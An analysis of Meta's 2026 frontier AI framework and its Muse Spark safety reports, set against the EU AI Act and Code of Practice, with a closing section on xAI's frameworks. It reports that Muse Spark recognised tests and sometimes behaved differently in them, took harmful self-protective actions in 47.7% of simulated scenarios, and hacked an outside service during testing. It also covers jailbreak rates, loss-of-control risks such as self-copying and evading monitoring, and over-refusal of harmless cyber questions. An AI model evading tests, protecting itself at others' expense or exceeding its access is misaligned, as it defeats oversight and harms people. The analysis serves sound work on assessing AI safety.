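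The Act would presume that a Meta model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is a systemic-risk model, but the model would fall well short of the compute criterion in Meta's framework. If it is Meta's new flagship, the framework will almost certainly cover it anyway under the capability criterion. If it is a cheaper model that Meta releases some months after the flagship and that is no better at anything dangerous, the framework probably won't cover it, unless the flagship had reached one of Meta's upper risk thresholds.

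All of Article 55 would still apply to that cheaper model. A signatory could save some work by showing that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office in a Model Report. Meta's framework doesn't require such a justification. The model adds little danger, but the framework still falls short of the Act as well as the Code. Meta could close this gap without rewriting the framework, because the framework's compute criterion also allows for "another threshold as may be defined by evolving standards or industry best practices".

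### Which risks it covers

Meta's framework covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks most fully. It distinguishes between known medium-impact weapons held by people with little skill, known high-impact weapons held by skilled groups, and new biological weapons. For cyber offence, it considers attacks on whole networks, automated discovery of unknown software flaws, and large-scale fraud.

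Meta's framework covers radiological and nuclear risks only in a section on "emerging" outcomes. Meta argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material, which a model cannot supply. This argument is reasonable, and METR's example framework uses it to leave nuclear weapons out of the tier that triggers safeguards. METR also leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to cause few deaths. But METR's hypothetical developer first selects the whole CBRN category for analysis. Meta has only said that it will keep consulting specialists on "whether and how" to test for these risks. A short written analysis for the AI Office could probably fill this gap.

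Meta defines loss of control much as the Code does, as people losing, and being unable to regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It tests for two ways this could begin. A developer might become unable to evaluate a model before release, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or unable to monitor the model in use. Meta leaves two other possibilities for research. People might lose the capacity to oversee AI decisions, or a model might escape containment by copying its own weights or acquiring money and computing power. The absence of the second from Meta's tests is notable because METR's description of the risk, based on the Code, specifically includes self-replication and power-seeking.

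The largest gap is harmful manipulation, the only one of the Code's four specified risks without a section in Meta's framework, even among the emerging outcomes. Because Meta runs some of the world's largest social networks, this might also be the risk the AI Office most expects it to address.

### How four criteria narrow systemic risk

Meta includes a risk only if it meets all four of these criteria:

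- plausible: Meta can identify how the harm would come about and simulate at least one scenario;
- catastrophic: the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible;
- net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects at once, or nothing feasible could prevent or repair them.

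The Act's definition of systemic risk is much wider. Significant harm to society as a whole can qualify if it can spread at scale, even if it isn't devastating, new or sudden.

Harm to democratic processes is a good test of the difference. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists it among the risks that signatories have to consider. If political operatives used a model for two years to hold private, tailored conversations with millions of voters, and trust in election results slowly collapsed, this could fall within the Act's definition of systemic risk, because it would harm society as a whole and spread through every product built on the model.

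Under Meta's criteria, the case would probably count as plausible, since researchers can simulate persuasion. Whether it is catastrophic is debatable. It could be net new, because a personal conversation with every voter would be unaffordable without AI. It fails the last criterion because the damage builds up over months and can be partly remedied. Journalists can expose the operation, the authorities can respond, and Meta can change the model or block the accounts. Failing one criterion is enough to exclude the risk from the framework.

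Meta acknowledges this result, writing that harms that unfold gradually or are partly remediable "remain serious" and that other safety and integrity processes deal with them. Those processes may do so, but the framework does not name them, so a reader cannot compare them with the Code. METR also considers how fast a harm develops and whether people can repair it, but only as factors in choosing additional risks. A slow harm can still be selected, and manipulation is always on the list.

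Meta also applies the fourth criterion inconsistently. Its cyber section includes "pig butchering", in which fraudsters spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking their savings. That harm is gradual too, and the police sometimes recover the money, so it is hard to see why slow political manipulation could not also qualify. Pig butchering is also a form of mass deception, which means Meta already covers the financial part of what the Code calls harmful manipulation.

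### Risk thresholds and test scores

Meta assigns each model to one of three risk thresholds before applying any safeguards. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios. It is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could make such a contribution, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta will release a high or critical model only after validated safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate or lower.

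The Code requires measurable tiers, and for cyber offence Meta goes into considerable detail. It starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten independent attempts at each. If the model succeeds at least once in 75% or more of cases in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete. This is a cautious first test. If p is the model's chance of solving an exercise in one attempt, it reaches the limit when:

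1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75, so p ≈ 0.13

A model that solves each exercise only about 13% of the time would therefore trigger the harder tests. Meta's example of a high result in those tests is a model that takes over a realistic corporate network, from first entry to final objective, without setting off standard alarms.

The figures for biological safeguards are less reassuring. In Meta's example, the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of attack techniques. In the same passage, Meta promises to ensure "consistent refusal" against the best known attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold under which up to 60% of answers under attack could be unsafe. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models.

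The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but gives no percentage to compare Meta's figures with. METR's example developer sets a much higher standard. Before release, it must verify that thousands of hours of attempts have not produced a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets round all the safeguards. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe this standard, so the AI Office would have to decide whether Meta's figures are good enough.

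One of the triggers for further testing on loss of control is that a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta has not yet published a score for large-scale fraud, but it promises to identify what currently limits fraudsters and then set thresholds.

The Code also requires a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working. Meta handles testing errors well. It tests versions of its models without safeguards, gives them tools and ample computing power, and fine-tunes them where outsiders could do the same. This should give a high estimate of what a model can do, but Meta does not say how far below a threshold a model must stay to allow for what the tests miss.

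Finally, Meta says it will consider both the benefits and the risks of its models when it decides how to develop and deploy them. The Code's acceptability test considers only risk. This difference has little effect in Meta's written framework, because the thresholds contain no exception for a dangerous model with large benefits, but it could matter in a borderline case.

### Who decides and who checks

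The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk are responsible for most of the process, including assigning a model's risk threshold. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve the release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and controls the Director's resources.

The Code describes one governance structure that it presumes to be sufficient, though it allows others. In that structure, a board committee oversees systemic risk, and at least one senior executive monitors it without also being responsible for research or product development. Meta's framework lacks that separation. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and the framework does not bar the Chief AI Officer from model development, which the title suggests is the main part of the job. Meta does have an internal team that reviews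 its risk management, and its board oversees "product and regulatory compliance" in general. It is also developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection against retaliation. The Code treats similar arrangements as signs of a healthy risk culture.

Under Meta's framework, outside experts take part in threat modelling and testing "where appropriate". The Code also often uses the word "appropriate", but its glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Meta doesn't define the word, so it can decide for itself when to involve outside experts, whereas a signatory to the Code has to justify not using outside evaluators.

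Meta argues that open releases let the wider community inspect its models, and the Code accepts downloadable weights as one way to give evaluators access. This argument does not apply to models that Meta keeps closed. For those, the framework contains nothing like the Code's commitment to give outside evaluators free access after release.

For high-risk models, Meta promises stronger access controls and protections against theft or tampering. For critical models, the most dangerous level, it oddly adds an exception for cost, promising controls only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Code contains no such exception, although measures should be proportionate to the risk and signatories may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. Meta also mentions "internal and external threat actors" without specifying how capable an attacker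 it means to keep out, which is the purpose of the Code's security goal.

### Incidents and reports

On incidents, Meta commits to a global response programme and to "reporting critical incidents as appropriate". It does not define a critical incident, name a recipient or set a deadline. If Meta had signed the Code and someone stole the weights of one of its models, it would have five days to tell the AI Office what happened, which model was involved and how it was responding. It would then have to update the report at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, add an analysis of the causes, and keep the records for at least five years.

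Meta is free to choose other deadlines and formats, but the Act requires it to report serious incidents. The phrase may be shorthand for "where the law requires", with the details in an internal manual. If so, Meta would need to show the Commission that manual.

Meta is more forthcoming about models that only its own staff use. It will regularly assess whether these models could cause a catastrophe and give "relevant authorities" a summary as appropriate, though it does not say which authorities. It will also send faster updates if capabilities rise unusually quickly. Signatories also assess risks throughout a model's life, but their Model Reports are due when a model goes on the market, and the Code does not separately require a report like the one Meta promises.

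For each new Frontier AI model, Meta will publish a preparedness report covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. The report will include comparisons with human experts where possible and explain any redactions as far as is safe. Meta also promises to publish a description of how each model should behave, similar to the one signatories give the AI Office. This is more than the Code requires companies to make public, since signatories need only publish summaries, and only where necessary.

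Meta's reports would give the AI Office less information than a signatory's. Meta need not include random samples of a model's answers or state the conditions under which its justification for release would fail. Its reports can also come later, because Meta can try a model on a small percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment and publish the report only at the wider release. If such a trial in Europe counted as placing the model on the market, a signatory would have to give the AI Office at least an interim report by the time the trial began.

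### What changed from 2025 to 2026

Meta (2025) published the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, five months before the final Code appeared and Meta refused to sign it. All the changes in the table below came after that refusal.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of a model's role | "Uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute" | Towards the Code |
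| Critical threshold | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Partly away |
| High threshold | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Little real change |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Away |
| Loss of control | Absent | A risk area | Towards |
| Test scores | No definitive figures for uplift | Example scores for several risks | Towards |
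| Final decision | "A leadership team" | Two named posts | Towards |
| Report on each model | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report with set contents | Towards |

The most important change is the new test of a model's role. The old test was whether a model would uniquely enable an outcome, which Meta defines as being "an essential controlling factor". Under the new test, the model need only substantially contribute, which means being "a material factor". If an attacker could get equally good help from a competitor's model, Meta's model would not be essential but could still be material. The old test therefore made it easier to discount a danger on the grounds that other companies' models also posed it. Meta now uses that test only for part of the critical threshold.

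A smaller edit has a similar effect. The 2025 version counted a harm as "net new" only if nobody could cause it with "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. The 2026 version compares the harm with what people could do without general-purpose AI. A harm is therefore no longer excluded just because models already on the market have made it common.

Meta's removal of "Stop" is partly a retreat. In 2025, Meta's policy was to automatically pause development of a model that appeared to be critical while it investigated. It now promises to continue development only if its risk assessment is complete and safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows that rule strictly, it must still stop until the safeguards work, and the Code's rule on proceeding has the same structure. But pausing is no longer the clear default, and the looser wording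 on access to critical models weakens the framework further.

The new label changes much less at the high threshold. The 2025 version had the label "Do not release" but also required staff to reduce the risk to moderate levels, after which release was possible.

The old pause also had a weakness, because Meta could change the test after seeing the result. After a critical finding, it could look for other barriers between the model and a catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, possibly at a lower threshold. The 2026 version drops this procedure, which brings the framework closer to the Code, which fixes the criteria in advance.

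The cyber section became broader in one respect and narrower in another. The first version covered attacks on fully patched corporate networks with the best available protection. The second also covers networks with ordinary defences, which are easier targets, but only if an attack causes large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", a phrase Meta does not define.

Meta's change log lists the main revisions without giving reasons for them, although Meta promises in the framework to justify each modification, as the Code requires signatories to do. In its announcement, Meta calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is fair on balance, but Meta does not mention there that it removed "Stop".

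### The framework as evidence of compliance

A framework describes how a company plans to do what Article 55 requires. Meta's framework can show that the company had a procedure on a certain date, who was responsible, and what results would require safeguards. Because Meta published it, the Commission can also see whether the company relaxes a threshold shortly before a release.

Meta's safety framework cannot show that Meta followed the procedure it sets out. The same is true of signatories' frameworks, so the Code requires them to review their own adherence, note any failures and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can request. Meta has promised to review its adherence but has not promised to publish the findings or send them to the AI Office.

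An item marked "missing" does not prove a breach either. Meta may assess manipulation under the other processes it mentions, or it may have sent the AI Office a confidential document about it. The Code acknowledges that a developer might achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". But Meta would have to prove such an outcome with test results and records. The framework contains no evidence on manipulation, so the proof would have to come entirely from other documents.

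The framework could also become evidence of intent or negligence, one of which the Commission must find before it can fine Meta. If Meta released a high-risk model without the safeguards it had publicly called necessary, it would struggle to argue that it had not understood the danger. Whether Meta keeps its promises has to be checked model by model, starting with the company's report on each one.

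## Meta's safety reports on its Muse Spark models

Meta launched Muse Spark, the large language model behind its Meta AI assistant, on 8 April 2026, the same day it announced its new safety framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the tests Meta ran under that framework and explains why it decided to release the model. The report contains more than 150 pages of methods and results and is the best public evidence of how Meta carries out the duties to evaluate a model and to assess and mitigate its risks.

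Meta applied the framework because it expected Muse Spark to be more capable than its earlier models. Meta's explanation does not include a figure for training compute. Meta found the model competitive with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on most measures. The Act's definition of a systemic-risk model covers models that match the most advanced ones, so Muse Spark is very probably one.

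The report is dated 28 April, but Meta described the report's findings on launch day, when it also told Fortune (2026) that it had evaluated the model extensively. If Meta first published the report on 28 April, it did so 14 business days after the launch, within the 15 that the Code can allow a signatory for its full report.

### Chemical and biological risks

Meta's most serious finding was in biology and chemistry. Meta started with standard tests of knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the expert baseline and level with GPT-5.4. Meta concedes that it is hard to tell from such scores how much a model would help a real attacker.

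Meta worked with Faculty, an AI company, on 44 tasks built around steps where an attacker would be likely to fail without help. These steps include synthesising a chemical agent, producing a biological one, and planning an attack. Meta called answers "possibly enabling" if they averaged at least 50% of the available points, and "likely enabling" if they averaged at least 70%. A version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training averaged at least 50% on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks.

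These results may understate the danger, because the model had no internet access or other tools. The scoring also had weaknesses, since an open-weight model graded all the answers, including its own, and Meta excluded the experts' lists of critical failures from the results because the experts disagreed about them. A second group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to an attack, and rated the model "high" before safeguards.

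The rating suggests that the framework's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" matters in practice. The best open-weight model in the comparison did about as well as Muse Spark, with 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 operational tasks, and Meta could have used that similarity to discount the danger under the old test.

To reduce the risk, Meta relied on refusals, measures against persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users' behaviour, but it published figures only for the refusals. Meta AI, the finished product, refused 98.0% of the harmful requests in BioTIER and 99.4% of those in Meta's own set on chemical weapons. When testers applied five standard jailbreak techniques to the BioTIER requests, it refused between 93% and 99%. The product did far better than the example limits of 80% and 40% in Meta's framework.

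These attacks were fixed, however, and a determined attacker would change tactics after each refusal. In a separate test covering all kinds of prohibited content, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark without its product safeguards. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 31.7%. Meta says it will look into adaptive attacks for its biological tests, but it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" without having included them.

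Meta also postponed a full assessment of one of its three biological threats, the risk that a model helps well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons, until a future deployment made one necessary. It believed that Muse Spark "may show similar risks" in this area, but justified the delay by the limited release, since users could reach the model only through Meta's own products and not through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use a model).

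### Cyber offence

Meta rated cyber risk as moderate based on the model's abilities, without counting safeguards. It started with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Given ten attempts at each exercise, Muse Spark solved 171 of the 198 in a collection Meta put together, and more than 75% in five of the six categories. If these are the exercises that Meta's framework refers to, the model reached the threshold for a provisional high rating. Meta does not mention that threshold in its cyber chapter, but it did run the harder tests that the framework then requires.

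Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran the most important of these tests. It gave Muse Spark 27 challenges that each tested a single skill and ten scenarios that required a complete attack across several machines, with 20 attempts at each. The model solved 19 of the 27 challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes its foundational knowledge as solid. It solved none of the ten scenarios, though it sometimes broke into the first machine before failing to move on to others.

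This is the best-supported rating in the report. Irregular used its own tools, and Meta found no significant difference when it repeated the challenges with a simpler set-up. Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, and Meta checked whether the simpler set-up had lowered that score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.2% with the same set-up, above the 66.6% Anthropic had reported, so the set-up probably didn't cause Muse Spark's lower score.

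Meta added safeguards, which also block some harmless questions from ordinary users. In its default mode, Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 11.0% for the model on its own.

To assess the risk of large-scale fraud, Meta used 852 scenarios from Charlemagne Labs in which the model tries to talk a sceptical simulated victim into an action such as clicking a link. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above the best of four open-weight models. Meta judged this advantage too small to change how fraudsters work, relying on Charlemagne Labs' analysis of what limits them. The model complied with 68.8% of these requests on its own but with less than 1% inside Meta AI.

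These scenarios are also the closest Meta's preparedness assessment comes to testing for harmful manipulation, a risk its framework leaves out. However, they test only whether a model can deceive one person for money. Meta's announcement mentions tests for ideological bias, but a politically balanced model can still help a campaign deceive voters.

### Loss of control

Meta tested for the two dangers in its framework (unreliable safety tests before release and evasion of monitoring) and rated the risk "moderate or lower".

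Meta argues in part that Muse Spark cannot yet speed up AI research so much that testing falls behind. The model solved 42.9% of software tasks that take a professional more than an hour, below Meta's warning level of roughly 50%. In machine-learning competitions, it won a medal in 15.8% of attempts, against a warning level of 60%. The second result is less certain than the wide gap suggests. Muse Spark stopped after about four hours on average, although it had 24, and infrastructure problems limited Meta to four rounds of tests instead of ten. Meta interprets the early stopping as a lack of ability, but different instructions might have kept the model working longer.

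The capability ratings also depend on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta then found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release. The model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests, 2.0% of samples from internal tests, and almost none from the internal tests of dangerous capabilities. These results are fairly reassuring about the capability ratings. However, as Meta acknowledges, a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and behavioural tests alone cannot rule that out.

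Muse Spark did badly in one of Meta's tests of its behaviour, which used simulated situations that tempt a model to harm others to protect itself or its goals. It took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta called the model's behaviour "within acceptable thresholds" and pointed out that Meta AI did not yet give it the autonomy it had in the simulations. That is a reasonable ground for a limited release, but it would not apply to a product in which the model acts on its own.

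### Who took part and who decided

Outsiders played a larger part than Meta's framework guarantees, since it calls for them only "where appropriate". Irregular and Apollo Research ran their own tests. A separate team of human testers found a few working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch. For biology and chemistry, Meta consulted Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes Meta's use of PropensityBench, an academic test developed with Scale AI.

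Outside checking was weakest in biology and chemistry, where the risk was highest. Specialists designed tests and reviewed some of the answers, but Meta ran the bottleneck tasks itself on an isolated computer cluster. The secrecy is understandable because the tasks contain dangerous information, but the AI Office could still ask to see them or have its own experts repeat them.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers on the risk ratings, and they consulted Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. They approved the release because safeguards had reduced the biological and chemical risk to "moderate or lower" and the other two risks were already at that level. Before the launch, Meta tried early versions on a small percentage of users, after preliminary assessments and with the biological and chemical safeguards switched on.

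### How the report compares with a Model Report

The Muse Spark report explains Meta's risk ratings, governance and security without mentioning the AI Act or the Code. It says only that the safeguards met "applicable legal and policy requirements". The security chapter uses two terms that also appear in the Act, "systemic risks" and "post-market monitoring", but they are weak evidence that Meta wrote the chapter with the AI Office in mind.

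Set against the contents of a signatory's Model Report, the public text looks like this:

| Content of a Model Report | What Meta published on Muse Spark |
|---|---|
| An estimate of each risk's likelihood and severity | A risk level for each of three areas, with no separate estimates of likelihood and severity |
| A detailed justification for accepting the risks | Reasons for all three areas, resting largely on refusal rates for biology and chemistry |
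| Conditions under which the justification would fail | Some stated limits: no API and no public weights |
| Evaluation results with at least five random samples each | Detailed results, but no random samples in the biological, chemical and cyber chapters |
| Reports by outside evaluators | Summaries of their findings |
| Security measures and the attackers they should stop | A short list of measures, with no level of attacker |
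| Monitoring after release | A general description, with details withheld |

Meta published far more about its evaluation methods and results than the summary that the Code asks signatories to make public. Its justification for the final risk rating is less complete. Meta shows that, for biology and chemistry, the model is dangerous without safeguards and refuses nearly all harmful requests with them. It does not estimate how much help a patient attacker could obtain from the harmful requests that the model still answers. The final rating therefore depends on judgement, which the Code would require a signatory to explain in detail.

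The security chapter is even less detailed. Meta says it keeps an inventory of its model weights, restricts access to them and watches for theft, but a reader cannot tell whether these controls would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

Some of the missing material may exist but be unpublished. Meta says it withholds details of its safeguards to avoid weakening them, and it also does not publish the figures from its general content safety tests. The AI Office could demand both, along with the bottleneck tasks and Apollo's full findings. It is not publicly known whether Meta has already supplied them. Unlike signatories of the Code of Practice, Meta has no standing commitment to do so.

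### Later models and their reports

Meta promised further reports if it released versions with different risks or offered the model in substantially different settings, and at first it kept that promise.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Published safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Full report, dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Date unclear | Shorter report, dated 3 June |
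| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Full report, dated 9 July |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | None found |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Assessment in the model card |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | None found |

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. The report includes only selected tests and leaves the risk levels unchanged. Meta assumed that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had not changed, because the chat interface offered none of the tools such attacks require.

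Version 1.1 was a bigger change, because Meta also offered it to outside developers through an API. Weiss (2026) reported the launch on 9 July, the date on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model solved 92.9% of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, up from 65.4%, and Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards. Meta cautiously raised the rating even though the model succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at Irregular's complete attacks, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5. The rate of harmful actions in the simulated temptations fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, an important improvement because the model could now act through developers' software.

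The API also reopened the question of new biological weapons, which Meta had postponed. Meta had said that the relevant computational skills mattered most where a model could use specialist tools directly, for instance through an API. But in its summary of the 1.1 results, Meta confirms the high rating only for the two threats it had assessed before.

No safety report on Muse Spark 1.2 or 1.3 has come to light, though Meta may have published one less prominently or sent one to the AI Office. The model catalogue APXML's *Muse Spark 1.2* dates that version to 5 August, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported the next one on 2 September. Meta's own framework seems to require a public report for 1.3, because it covers any model that is reasonably likely to be more capable in cyber offence. According to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges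 closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang called 1.3 the company's biggest jump in performance yet and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. A model that much better at coding could well be more capable in cyber offence.

Wang also cited extensive safety testing and said that 1.3 asks for confirmation before irreversible actions. Outsiders cannot check the claim about testing without published results. Meta's governance also doesn't separate promotion from risk assessment, since Wang promotes the model's performance and is one of the two people who decide how dangerous it is.

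A later report should also cover an incident with version 1.1. The Next Web writes that the model hacked an outside service during testing, mainly because a testing supplier had left its systems online with safeguards disabled. Meta said in its first report that future ones would include relevant incidents from pre-release deployments. Testing at a supplier may fall outside that wording, but the incident is directly relevant to how well Meta contains its models.

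A decision to delay a model could be checked in a similar way. If Meta held a model back because of its framework, its report on that model should identify the test result or missing safeguard that caused the delay and explain what changed before release. A documented case would be strong evidence that Meta follows its thresholds even when they are inconvenient, and much stronger evidence than a general statement that safety caused the delay.

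### Why publishing the weights does not remove the duties

In August 2026 Meta returned to open-weight models. It released Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. In early September Meta still planned to publish those weights but had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

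The Act's open-source exemption from the two documentation duties does not cover systemic-risk models. That classification depends on a model's capabilities and training compute, which do not change when the developer publishes the weights. The Next Web explains that even less capable models need a genuinely free licence to qualify, with no ban on commercial use or limit on the number of users.

The exemption excludes systemic-risk models for good reason. A company that downloads a model can examine its architecture and test it directly, so it depends less on the developer's documents. But it cannot learn from the weights how the developer tested the model, which tests went badly or how the developer judged the risks. The AI Office needs that information most for the models that could do the most harm, and a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

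Muse Glimmer probably does qualify for the exemption. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, its model card, describes a model with about 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. The model would therefore reach the systemic-risk threshold at:

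10^25 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion tokens

That would be a very large amount of text for a model this small. The estimate is not conclusive, because Meta trained Glimmer partly on Muse Spark's outputs, and the computing power used to produce them might also count.

Meta places Glimmer outside its framework because the model is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but it still assessed Glimmer's risks. It tested Glimmer's biological and chemical knowledge and rated the risk "moderate or lower". It inferred the same rating for cyber offence and loss of control from Muse Spark's ratings. The inference is sound for cyber offence because Muse Spark received that rating without counting any safeguards. For biology and chemistry, Muse Spark was rated high without safeguards, so the same inference would not have worked and Meta was right to test Glimmer separately.

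Publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would be a much more serious step. Meta rated version 1.1 high for both biological and cyber risk before safeguards, and 1.2 is probably at least as capable. Several safeguards that lowered those ratings, such as product filters and user monitoring, work only while Meta runs the model. Anyone with the weights could run the model without these safeguards and train it to stop refusing. Meta's testers got past most refusals on the bottleneck tasks just by changing the model's instructions.

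Meta left malicious retraining out of its first assessment because users had no access to the weights. Before publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta would need to test versions that outsiders had retrained and show that the risk stayed "moderate or lower" without protection from Meta's own systems.

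## xAI's safety frameworks before and after it signed

By signing the Safety and Security chapter, xAI promised to write a safety framework with the contents the Code lists, so its framework, unlike Meta's, can be checked against the company's own promise. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and has since issued three finished versions. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December 2025. The latest version found, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

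All three finished versions date from after 31 July 2025, when xAI announced that it would sign. The August version can still serve as the "before" text because it came less than three weeks later and does not mention the Code, the AI Act or the EU. The December version does not mention them either. The Code first appears in xAI's public framework eleven months after the announcement.

### The three versions

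| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Malicious use (CBRN and cyber) and loss of control | The same, including "catastrophic risk" as California defines it | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Numerical thresholds | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries; dishonesty below 1 in 2 | The same | None |
| Named tests | Six | The same | None |
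| Release rule | Weighs "various factors"; benefits may outweigh a measured risk | The same, plus a review before release | Release only if the risks are acceptable |
| Outside evaluation of models | Outside cyber tests; named partners for biology | The same | No commitment |
| Security | Enough to stop a motivated non-state actor | The same, with some measures listed | A Security Goal that also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
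| Incidents | Steps xAI "may" take, including telling the police | The same, plus ways of detecting incidents | Investigation, and reports to authorities where the law requires them |

In August 2025, xAI focused on requests that could foreseeably contribute to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It worked with SecureBio, RAND and two other expert bodies to list the steps toward biological and chemical weapons that its models should not help with: planning an attack, evading supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and doing the laboratory work. Filters checked conversations for these topics and returned a short refusal when they found them.

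xAI gave less attention to the other weapons. It judged nuclear and radiological risks acceptable, partly because states control the materials strictly, which is also Meta's argument. For cyberattacks it relied on ordinary refusals, since outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional.

A system had to meet both thresholds before release. For biology and chemistry, xAI and SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions, and the system had to answer fewer than 5% of the restricted ones. For loss of control, xAI used MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. The system's dishonesty rate had to be below 50%.

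xAI also left itself a way round a bad result. It could release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risk that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help trusted defenders more.

The December revision was mainly a response to California's new law on frontier AI developers, which took effect two days later. xAI declared that the framework complied with the law and replaced its own figure of 100 deaths with the law's, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. It also required the staff responsible for each risk to carry out periodic audits, and promised that before using a model widely inside the company, it would check whether the model might evade oversight. xAI copied most of the rest from the August version, and a footnote and a page number from that document ended up in the middle of a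 sentence about biology tests.

### How the June 2026 text follows the Code

In June 2026 xAI rewrote the framework based on the Code. Two footnotes cite the Code's Safety and Security chapter, one as the source of xAI's terminology and the other as the basis for its choice of risks. The framework's four risk domains are the four risks the Code specifies. xAI adds that the harms may affect "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole", which is the list in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

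xAI's steps also follow the Code's order. xAI lists possible risks, decides which are systemic and writes scenarios for them. It then gathers background information, evaluates the model, works out how the harm might occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Finally, it compares the result with its acceptance criteria, including a safety margin, and decides whether to continue developing the model, release it or allow its use. xAI's wording for this last step is identical to that of the Code's Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

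Some of these changes alter what xAI has promised to do. It now commits to proceeding only if it finds each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. This is the Code's rule, and it is much stricter than the one xAI used in 2025. xAI has also removed the clause that let benefits outweigh a measured risk.

The new Security Goal is also more ambitious. It is a separate document that must identify the attackers xAI intends to keep out, and xAI will review it every year. In 2025 the company aimed only to stop thieves without state backing, and it claimed that its protections were sufficient for that. It now aims to stop a wider group of attackers but does not claim that its protections are sufficient against them. It cites a US government security standard and SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors test a company's controls over a period of time.

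xAI now says it "will" investigate the causes of incidents and send authorities a report within the legal deadlines, whereas before it listed steps it "may" take. This is firmer than Meta's promise to report "as appropriate". xAI does not mention the AI Office or the Code's deadlines of two to 15 days, but by signing it committed to report to the office within those deadlines.

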